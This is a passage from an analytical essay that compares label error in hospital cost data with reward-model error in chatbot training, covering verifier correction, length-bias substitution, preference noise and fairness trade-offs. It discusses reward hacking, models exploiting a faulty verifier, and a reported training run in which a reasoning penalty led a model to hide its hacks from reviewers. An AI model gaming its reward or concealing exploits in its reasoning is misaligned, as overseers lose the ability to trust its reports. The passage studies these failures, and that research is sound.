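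Experiments that Gupta and Joshi review support targeting corrections. In one, a model learned from its own most common answers instead of an answer key. Supplying correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems prevented its performance from collapsing when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random. Rule-based checkers of maths answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, so another method has a small model recheck only the rejected answers. This gained 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6 per cent more training time. In a third experiment, checking 16 sample programs per task was enough to predict which software tests would pass faulty code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem.

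Better labels must be much more frequent once a policy can exploit the error. Egashira and colleagues had to use a correct verifier at every second training step to prevent collapse in their arithmetic experiments, and the models still kept producing the word that fooled the faulty verifier.

### Information from outside the data

A biased dataset doesn't contain enough information to determine its error rates. In the medical example, 46 per cent of the patients had a diagnosis because 60 per cent were ill and doctors missed some ill patients and diagnosed some healthy ones. The records would be the same if 46 per cent were ill and doctors made no mistakes. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most correction methods need the error rates, and that researchers either assume them or estimate them with clean labels, repeated noisy labels or further assumptions. Repeated labels are the cheapest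 of these, but they may repeat the same mistakes, as Kohli's judges show.

Wang, Liu and Li cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that applies to rewards. Without some assumption about how the reward is wrong, any learning system can be misled. Each remedy needs a different piece of outside information:

| Remedy | What a hospital needs to know | What a chatbot developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
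| Correct the loss | How often records miss illness in each group | How often judges are wrong about each kind of answer |
| Combine measures | Which measures don't depend on access to care | Which judges make different mistakes |
| Buy better labels | Whose records are doubtful, and how to measure their health | Which answers are doubtful, and who can judge them reliably |

Hospitals can more easily meet the needs in the first column because they often record race and can give a sample of patients the same blood test. But they can't run a test now to find out how healthy a patient was three years ago. A chatbot developer can ask for a new judgement of any answer at any time, but has to guess which features make the old judgements wrong. Further training may also change those features before the new judgements arrive.

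## What changes when the system's choices alter the error?

To correct its records, a hospital has to measure how often they are wrong and assume that the mistakes will stay the same. A developer who corrects a verifier makes the same assumption. But acting on a proxy can change its error, and training pushes a chatbot towards whatever the reward overrates. A remedy that needs a fixed error might therefore work for labels but fail for rewards, which is the main challenge to the strong form of the claim.

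A decision can change the average error by changing the error on each case or by changing how common each case is. If p is the share of each kind of case, then

change in average error = Σ p_new (e_new − e_old) + Σ (p_new − p_old) e_old.

Enrolling a patient in a care programme changes the error on that patient, because extra appointments raise the bill while the patient's health improves. Training a chatbot against a fixed reward model changes how common each response is, but not the error on that response. In the example of the chatbot that sometimes fabricates, the reward model overrates every fabrication by 10 points. Strong training raises the share of fabrications from 0.2 per cent to 92 per cent, so the average error rises from 0.02 points to 9.2.

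### Decisions that change a patient's record

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish outcomes that depend on the decision from outcomes that don't. If an AI system helps someone judge how nutritious a meal is, their judgement doesn't change the meal's nutritional value. But a loan, a tutoring programme or a child welfare investigation can change the outcome that a model predicts. Many real systems inform decisions that affect the outcome, whereas laboratory studies of people working with AI often use tasks in which the decision has no effect.

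When a decision can change the outcome, a developer has to specify which decision the prediction assumes. A school that offers tutoring needs to know which students would fail without it. Suppose the school has tutored its weakest students and most of them passed. A model trained on those records will predict that similar students will pass, and the school may then stop tutoring the students it was helping most.

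The decision can also change how well the proxy measures the target. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, looked for this effect in the synthetic copy of Obermeyer's hospital data. They divided patients into high and low groups by cost and by need, judging need by active chronic conditions. Both divisions were at the 55th percentile, the lower of the hospital's two cut-offs.

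| Patients | Number | Low-need patients with high costs (false positives) | High-need patients with low costs (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 37% | 38% |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 452 | 64% | 13% |

We would expect this pattern if enrolled patients get closer medical attention and so cost more than equally ill patients outside the programme. But the hospital enrolled people partly because it expected them to be expensive, so the enrolled group might have included many healthy people with high bills even if the programme had changed nothing. Guerdan and colleagues accept that enrolment was not random and that unrecorded differences could explain the gap. They also think the finding about race probably stands, since Obermeyer's team found no sign that the programme affected Black and White patients differently.

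Whatever its cause, the difference ruins a correction that uses one pair of error rates for everyone. Suppose half of a group of enrolled patients truly have high needs. The cost records will then mark 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 75.5 per cent of them as high-need. If an analyst applies the same correction as for a verifier's rewards, using the rates for all patients, the true share comes out as

(0.755 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37 − 0.38) = 1.54,

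or 154 per cent of the group, which is impossible. With the rates for enrolled patients, it gives

(0.755 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64 − 0.13) = 0.50.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore use the standard loss correction with separate error rates for each treatment. One model learns from enrolled patients and predicts need with the programme, while another learns from the rest and predicts need without it. Because hospitals don't enrol people at random, each patient also gets a weight. With T for the treatment and X for the patient's recorded details, the weight for a patient who received treatment t is

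P(T = t) / P(T = t | X).

An enrolled patient who resembles those hospitals usually don't enrol therefore counts for more. This works only if the records capture everything that affected both enrolment and the outcome, and if every type of patient had some chance of being enrolled and some chance of not being enrolled. The method also assumes that error rates are the same for all patients within each treatment. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be unreasonable, including for Obermeyer's data, and suggest combining their method with corrections for each group.

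They tested the method on artificial data, where they knew what would have happened to everyone under either decision. The table averages their results over five combinations of error rates, with 60,000 cases each.

| What the model allows for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither measurement error nor treatment | 53% |
| Measurement error only (trained on perfect labels) | 61% |
| Treatment only | 65% |
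| Both, with estimated error rates | 67% |
| Both, with the true error rates | 74% |
| Nothing to correct (trained on the true outcomes under the right treatment) | 77% |

Perfect labels alone were not enough, because they still mixed the outcomes of treated and untreated people. Correcting for measurement error lost much of its benefit when the researchers had to estimate the error rates. In two of the five combinations, a model that ignored measurement error did better than one that used estimated rates to correct for it.

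Estimating the rates requires outside knowledge about at least some cases. For example, if a reliable test shows that certain patients have no risk of a disease, any diagnoses among them are false positives. If other patients are certain to have the disease, the share of them without a diagnosis is the false negative rate. In data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, the highest predicted risk of developing a chronic condition was about 85 per cent, so estimates that assumed some people were certain to develop one were biased.

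A hospital can list its decisions and look for patients who received each one, but a chatbot's decisions are its responses, and a developer can't estimate a separate error rate for every response the chatbot might write.

### When a repair moves the error

Changing a reward also changes which responses become common during training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran the training four times with each penalty.

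| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Scores on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy either, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues expected confidence to rise because a length penalty discourages hedging. They call this *reward bias substitution*, in which a developer removes one bias from the reward and training exploits another associated with it.

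The experiment shows that the penalty did harm, but it is weaker evidence that overconfidence was the reason. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 0.04, and a small model may answer worse when it can use fewer words. By the paper's definition, a repair counts as substitution if another bias shifts and true reward doesn't improve, whether or not the shift caused the loss.

Flattery is another possible substitute. The researchers collected 14,375 answers from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although the training experiment found no clear change in flattery.

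Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published repairs for length bias on five reward models. One repair reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to a set of general requests. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of these the correlation was stronger than before the repair. Training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so the overall correlation was the wrong measure. When they used the repaired scores to choose among answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

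A better score on the same audit can't solve this problem. Suppose a reward model gives bonuses for length and confidence, and a developer removes the length bonus:

| Answer | True reward | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and careful | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Padded | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Short and overconfident | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

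Before the repair, strong training makes any chatbot that can write padded, overconfident and careful answers give padded ones, worth 4. After the repair, it gives overconfident answers, worth 1. But a second chatbot that never writes overconfident answers switches from padded answers to careful ones, worth 5. The repair harms the first chatbot and helps the second, yet every audit score is the same for both because the audit uses the same fixed set of answers. An auditor who knew the true rewards would see that the reward model overrates overconfident answers, but could not tell which chatbot would start giving them.

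In a similar proof, Lamparth and colleagues keep the audit, the reward and the repair the same and change only the starting policy. Four starting policies lead to four different outcomes: success, success with a side effect on another bias, substitution, and overcorrection, where true reward falls without any other bias shifting. The theorem covers every score that depends only on the audit distribution. An auditor who also knew exactly how often each chatbot gave each answer could predict the result in my table's example by calculation, but nobody can do that for all the responses of a real chatbot.

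The remedy is to test the responses that training produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing a chatbot trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original, if the comparison covers true reward and every other bias of concern. They recommend a short training run or best-of-n sampling, with at least two starting models from different families. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

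None of the 30 published works surveyed reported enough to show that a repair had succeeded. Twelve reported better responses after optimisation but did not measure the other biases. Even the full test rules out substitution only among the biases the developer has listed, and someone still has to judge the true quality of the responses.

A penalty can also remove the signs that an auditor looks for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2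 to 36.4 per cent.

### How a low average error can hide a large loss

Even if a developer makes the reward model more accurate on average before training starts, it can still have large errors on rare responses. If the average size of the error is ε, the error on a kind of response that makes up a share q of the data can be as large as ε/q. For the fabrications, this is 0.02/0.002, or 10 points.

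Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They define a policy's *regret* as the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, divided by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. In the fabrication example, the reward model's average error is 0.3 per cent of the range of true rewards, but at an optimisation pressure of 2, the chatbot's regret is 92 per cent.

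If the reward model's training data cover every possible response, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the allowed error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response. Language models can produce an enormous number of responses, most with tiny probabilities, so the required accuracy is unachievable in practice.

More varied data may not help either. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives harmful instructions with every space replaced by a cat emoji, a style that the reward model has probably never learned to penalise. If there are more than 100 such styles, at least one must make up less than 1 per cent of the data. A reward model could give that style the highest possible reward and still have an average error below 1 per cent of the reward range. A policy that always used the style would then receive the highest possible reward while being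 as harmful as possible.

RLHF can produce high regret even with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that this can happen if, for every prompt, the starting policy gives a low enough probability to some bad response. The correlation bound gives a more useful guarantee because it limits both how far the policy has moved and how wrong the proxy was at the start.

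These worst-case results prove that a reward model with a low average error could be disastrous, but they don't show how often training produces one. Fluri and colleagues call them weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

The same arithmetic applies to a small group of patients. Black patients were 12 per cent of those in Obermeyer's study, so the average size of the error for them could be about eight times the overall average. But using the cost label does not greatly increase their share of patients. An auditor who samples each group separately can find the error, and the group will probably still be about the same size after the audit.

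### People who respond to a predictor

When people act on a model's predictions, they can also change the data it will face. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. Suppose patients would cost $10,000 a year on average without a care programme, and a hospital provides another $200 of care for every $1,000 of predicted cost. A model that predicts $10,000 then leads to costs of $12,000. If the hospital retrains the model on those costs, it predicts $12,000, and costs rise to $12,400. With further retraining, the prediction and the cost both settle at $12,500. If each $1,000 of predicted cost led to more than $1,000 of extra care, costs would keep rising.

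Retraining can therefore restore the accuracy of a prediction that affects its own outcome, but only its accuracy in predicting the label. At $12,500 the model predicts average cost perfectly, yet cost may still be a poor measure of illness.

*Strategic classification* concerns people who know how a score works and change their behaviour to raise it. Suppose a patient needs 10 points for a place in the programme, and clinics can raise a patient's score by recording extra diagnoses. If a place is worth 3 to a clinic and each extra point costs 1 in staff time, the clinic will add up to 3 points. The hospital can raise the cut-off to 13, so that this clinic's patients again need a true score of 10. But at a clinic with fewer staff, each extra point may cost 3, so the clinic will add only 1 and its patients will need a true score of 12. No single cut-off can treat both clinics' patients equally,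 so the clinics' response has created a differential error that wasn't in the original records.

A clinic maximises the value of a place minus the cost of changing the record. RLHF has the same form, since it maximises

E_π[R̃] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term limits the chatbot as cost limits the clinic, but it grows very differently. A clinic pays for every extra point, while the chatbot's penalty depends on how rare a response was at the start. Raising a response's probability from p to 1 adds a penalty of ln(1/p)/β points, so a response that is 1,000 times rarer adds only 6.9/β points more. In the fabrication example, a fabrication scores 4 points more than a good answer, which outweighs the extra penalty for its rarity once β is above 1.38, so fabrications take over between β = 1 and β = 2.

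Training also searches for ways to raise a score more thoroughly than clinic staff do. Staff may have to guess which diagnoses raise a score, and may hesitate to record a false diagnosis. A training algorithm gets a score for every response it tries, and a trick that works on one prompt can spread to many others. Still, Kerr's insurance clerks found a profitable rule without an algorithm, and new clerks quickly learned it. Responding to a score isn't always cheating. A patient who quits smoking to lower a risk score becomes healthier, and a chatbot that replaces poor answers with good ones improves.

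### A difference of degree

Best-of-n sampling suggests that old measurements of error become less useful gradually as the reward model chooses from more responses. If a policy that searches for errors were different in kind from a hospital's fixed label, we would expect a clear point at which those measurements stopped being useful. The table uses the same fabricating chatbot and reward model in every row and changes only the number of responses from which the reward model picks the best.

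| Responses to choose from | Share of fabrications | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 18% | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | 86% | −4.19 |

Choosing the best of n responses makes any response at most n times as common as before. With 4 or 10 responses to choose from, the average error therefore stays small, and an audit done before optimisation is still a reasonable guide. With 1,000, the audit is almost useless, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

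Substitution does not require a policy that searches for responses either. Lamparth and colleagues cite work on ordinary prediction in which a model that can no longer use one misleading cue relies more on another. The hospital case would become more like the chatbot's if clinics used software that tried thousands of combinations of diagnoses and submitted the one with the highest score. The hospital's old error rates would then soon be out of date.

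The best argument that the two problems differ in kind is practical. Guerdan and colleagues' correction needs a list of possible decisions and enough past cases of each. A hospital with two options can meet this condition, though 452 enrolled patients is a small sample. Strong optimisation moves a chatbot towards responses that were almost absent from the data, so there are too few past cases of them, and more careful statistics on the same data can't supply more.

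But this is a limit on what the data can show, and a hospital would face it too if it introduced a treatment nobody had received before. In both settings, a fixed correction is reliable only while the new decisions resemble the ones used to measure the error. A developer can limit optimisation to keep the chatbot's responses similar, or let them change and measure the error again on the new responses.

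## What if there is no agreed true target?

The error e is the proxy minus the target, so it exists only if the target does. Illness is fairly clearly a real target, since a patient has kidney disease whether or not a doctor has recorded it, and a better test would find it. It is less obvious that each chatbot answer has a true worth, or each defendant a true risk, that someone could measure. People may disagree about what "worth" and "risk" mean, and some may have no opinion at all.

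### Constructs and validity

Social scientists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call such a thing a *construct* and the procedure that turns it into a number an *operationalisation*. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these terms to algorithmic fairness. They argue that many harms arise because computer scientists treat the number as if it were the construct.

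A measure should first be *reliable*, which means it gives similar answers when nothing has changed. Many American school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and his teaching can hardly have changed that much. A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also examine its *construct validity*. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into seven aspects:

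| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | Sicker patients generally do cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Costs also depend on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low test-based score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Costs differ by race among equally ill patients |
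| Predictive | Does it predict other facts that it should? | Patients with equal predicted costs had unequal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers know about the construct? | Students from rich families have low incomes but good health, which is odd if income measures social status |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Only 18 per cent of the patients selected for extra care were Black |

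Validity is a matter of degree, and agreement between measures can be misleading. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other risk scores based on arrests, because they share a fault. Latent-variable models of health have the same weakness.

These checks can expose a bad measure of need, but someone still has to argue that need is the right target. The hospital programme is meant for the patients who will benefit most, and someone with five well-controlled illnesses may need a lot of care but gain little from extra appointments. If the target is benefit, even a perfect measure of illness will have some error as a measure of that target.

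Jacobs and Wallach call some constructs *essentially contested*, because people understand them in conflicting ways that no measurement could reconcile. Fairness is their main example. Perfect records of who reoffended would not settle the dispute between ProPublica and the defenders of COMPAS if the groups reoffended at different rates, because one side wants equal error rates and the other wants calibrated scores. Jacobs and Wallach see the dispute as a disagreement about values that both sides expressed in mathematics, which made it harder for the people affected to take part. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that judge other models' answers.

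### Noise around a preference, or no preference

A reward model has a target only if the people who supply its training data have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

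Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, a treatment attracts more people when it is described by its 90 per cent survival rate than by its 10 per cent death rate. Some answers are *measurement artefacts*, such as a high rating from someone who misread the task. The rest reflect genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable over time and across wordings.

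The researchers looked for these in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where one person had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

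Non-attitudes made up 57 per cent of these cases, but the researchers had selected the cases for inconsistency, so the figure does not show how common non-attitudes are in general. They also judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of a generic exchange was a non-attitude is therefore largely a result of how they sorted the cases.

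PluriHarms provides a broader test. It contains people's ratings of how harmful different prompts are, including three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 71 per cent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other, and in 17 per cent they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

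The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

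Inconsistency alone can't show whether a preference is weak or absent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days. They chose the same side 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called one response much better, but only 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better. Leaving aside the option of a tie, two very different explanations fit the second figure. People might lean slightly one way on every pair and choose their favourite 71 per cent of the time. Or they might have a firm view on 17 per cent of pairs and toss a coin on the rest:

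0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59 and 0.17 + 0.83 × ½ ≈ 0.59.

Even a third session would not tell these explanations apart, because they also predict the same rate of agreement across three sessions. Over ten sessions, though, people with slight leanings would make the same choice every time on 3 per cent of pairs, compared with 17 per cent for people with a few firm views.

If people lean slightly towards one response, that leaning is a target, and averaging many judgements recovers it. If they choose at random with equal odds, there is no target to recover, but their choices cancel out on average. People without a view rarely choose so evenly, though. Suppose that people with a view are evenly split between two responses, while 40 per cent of annotators have no view and pick the longer response 70 per cent of the time. The longer response then wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58 per cent of comparisons,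 and by the Bradley-Terry formula it scores 0.32 points more. Hiring more annotators would make that figure more precise but would not remove the bias towards length.

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a more detailed model of noise could account for all these answers. They reply that each kind of answer needs its own treatment. A developer should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where people misread it. Repeating questions also fails to reveal some problems. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently while judging different things.

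### Preferences that depend on the annotator's state

A preference can also be real but temporary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged stress may start to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If a share f of judgements comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply from p₀ to p₀ + δ, the pooled chance is

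p₀ + fδ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the comforting reply scores 0.12 points more than it otherwise would. At an optimisation pressure of β = 10, ideal training would multiply the odds of the comforting reply over the other by exp(10 × 0.12), or about 3.3.

Adding annotators doesn't shrink this shift if the new ones work under the same conditions. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. By the formula Kohli applied to AI judges, 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones.

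All these numbers are illustrative, and there is no direct evidence yet that the effect exists in preference data. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label unsafe material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit. They predict that annotators will favour unconditional comfort more as their exposure to distressing content grows, but only companies have the records to test this. Outsiders can test whether models show the expected pattern, strong on prompts about grief or loneliness and weak on factual questions. The proposed pilot would test whether the measurements work. It would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, and measure features such as how early a reply affirms the user's feelings. A positive result could not show that annotators' stress was the cause, because the versions also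 differ in training data and methods.

Such an audit might show that preferences shift with stress, but it could not show which state supplies the true reward. A distressed annotator may understand better than a calm one what a grieving user wants to hear, though perhaps not what would help them, so the calm annotator's preferences are not necessarily the right target.

### When a majority and an average disagree

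Even if everyone has firm and stable preferences, pooling them requires a further choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who is choosing, what mood they are in or which instructions they received. Suppose two groups value responses A and B like this:

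| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets a reward 0.41 points higher than B. A chatbot trained hard on this reward will give A, although B is worth 0.3 more on average. Comparisons record only which response each person chose, so the reward doesn't reflect that the majority barely prefers A while the minority strongly prefers B.

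Fitting the same data differently can't fix this. If the minority valued A at 0.89 instead of 0, they would still choose B, so the comparisons would be identical. But A's average value would be 0.96, making it the better response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

They also prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the usual method instead produces a reward model that ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each one wins against the others. The winner can therefore depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 51 per cent of people rank three responses D, E, F, 39 per cent rank them E, F, D, and 10 per cent rank them F, E, D. D beats each rival by 51 to 49. But E beats F by 90 to 10, so E wins 69.5 per cent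 of its comparisons on average and gets the highest score. Without F in the data, D would come first.

The reward model does rank responses by average value if, for example, people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. This condition resembles the requirement that error be non-differential. The example with two groups does not meet the condition, because everyone agrees about B and all the disagreement concerns A.

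Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this becomes a fairness problem. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the information lose a great deal. The same fault in the reward makes the policy both worse on average and unfair to low-income students.

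Their partial remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of values for each response. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher 25 per cent of the time. One version of the new method, which scored each response near the bottom of its range, did so 13 per cent of the time but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. The new method still learns from comparisons, so the general result applies to it too.

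Randomness in people's choices can help, because it can show how strongly each group prefers a response. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) divides the best achievable average value by the average value that training achieves, which gives 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in the example. It assumes that people choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the strength of their preferences. If the two groups follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority picks A only 52 per cent of the time and the minority picks it 29 per cent of the time. A then wins 43 per cent of comparisons overall, so B gets the higher score. If people choose much less randomly, A wins again.

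So far, we have counted A's victory as an error because we took average value as the target, which requires one person's 0.9 to mean the same as another's. Someone who thinks every person should have an equal vote would say the reward model got the right answer.

### The case against fixing a target

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness is a property of a whole system of decisions, not of an algorithm's statistics. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within a county, releases rose about equally for both groups. An auditor who examined only the scores could not have predicted the disparity.

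Narayanan's deeper objection is that an algorithm needs a goal before it can learn a policy, whereas officials, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959, can't settle their values first. They find out how much they value safety relative to liberty by choosing between actual policies, and a ranking they adopt in one case may not hold in the next. Demanding a target in advance therefore lets the most persistent party choose it, or leaves the choice to programmers who pick whatever is convenient. In organ allocation, Narayanan says, algorithms have given priority to saving the most life over other moral considerations, with little public debate. He thinks democratic politics should settle such questions.

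Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* presents the difficulty as a dilemma. A utility function that includes everything people value is too complicated to write down, while one simple enough to use leaves things out. Neth builds on a model in which every valued feature uses up limited resources. In this model, maximising a proxy that ignores some features eventually drives the ignored features to their minimum, because any resources they still use could be moved to features that raise the proxy.

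For example, suppose a society values happiness x and beauty y equally, can measure only happiness, and must keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. If it starts with 3 units of each, its total is 6. Maximising happiness leaves it with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a lower total. If it starts with 2 units of each, the same final state is a slight improvement. Harm therefore depends on the starting point. Neth's condition for harm is that some ignored feature matters so much that reducing it to its minimum would always leave things worse than they are now. The result describes only where optimisation ends, so a proxy may still do good along the way.

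This argument needs little agreement about the target. Neth's condition requires only that outcomes be ordered from worse to better, and the ordering may have gaps. People who could never agree on a numerical value for beauty can still agree that a world without any would be worse than theirs.

### Comparing several candidates

The same idea suggests that an auditor could answer the sceptics by writing down several candidate targets and looking for conclusions that hold under all of them. Each candidate has its own error, and the earlier results about calibration and policies apply to each one separately.

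Obermeyer's team trained three models, including one to predict total costs and one to predict avoidable costs. The patients ranked highest by the avoidable-cost model accounted for more of both the avoidable costs and the chronic conditions than those ranked highest by the total-cost model. A hospital could therefore reject total cost as a label without deciding whether its programme should target avoidable costs or chronic conditions. Many cases of reward hacking are just as clear. For example, no plausible target for a chatbot favours confident fabrications.

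Such comparisons are worth making because the choice of target can have large effects. Using health data, *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, 2023) found that results can vary more between reasonable targets than between nearly equally accurate models of one target.

But the comparison doesn't settle which of the two remaining labels to use. The top group from the chronic-conditions model had more of the chronic illness and less of the avoidable cost than the top group from the avoidable-cost model, so a hospital has to decide how much each matters. The case against total cost also depends on who lists the candidate targets. An insurer might add total spending as a third, and the total-cost model is the best of the three at identifying patients with high total spending. In the dialect case, the list would have to include what speakers of African American Language want from a chatbot,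 and a developer can't assume what that is.

A list of candidate targets can also leave out something important, as Neth points out about sets of proxies. And if annotators have no preference, listing candidates doesn't create one. A developer can replace "which is more helpful?" with separate questions about whether a reply is accurate, comforting or practical. People may answer those more consistently, but the developer must then decide how much added comfort would justify a loss of accuracy, and the annotators' answers don't determine that.

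## Which failures would remain with a perfect target?

Even if people agreed on the target and could measure it exactly, a system could still make wrong predictions more often for one group, and it could still fail on cases unlike those it trained on. But e would be zero for every patient and every answer, so two groups of patients with the same calibrated score would have the same average need. The policy bound would also be zero, so the policy with the most proxy reward would have the most true reward.

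### Equal predictive value, unequal mistakes

A model trained on perfect labels would still make errors, because the recorded facts rarely determine what will happen. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when a yes-or-no prediction is imperfect, groups with different true rates of the outcome generally can't have equal results on every measure of error.

Suppose a share p of a group will reoffend, which is the group's *base rate*. A score flags some people as high-risk but misses a share FNR of the reoffenders (the false negative rate), so it correctly flags p(1 − FNR) of the group. Let PPV, the *positive predictive value*, be the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For each correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. All the wrong flags fall on the 1 − p who won't reoffend, so their false positive rate is

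FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ. The table uses 1,000 people from each group, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 400 | 160 |
| Others the score flags | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

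A high-risk flag means the same thing in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more than such people in the second.

In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, the recorded rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. Because these rates differed and the score's predictive value was about equal for both groups at the usual cut-offs, its error rates had to differ. Undetected reoffending may distort the recorded rates, but perfect records would end the conflict between equal predictive value and equal error rates only if the true rates of reoffending were equal.

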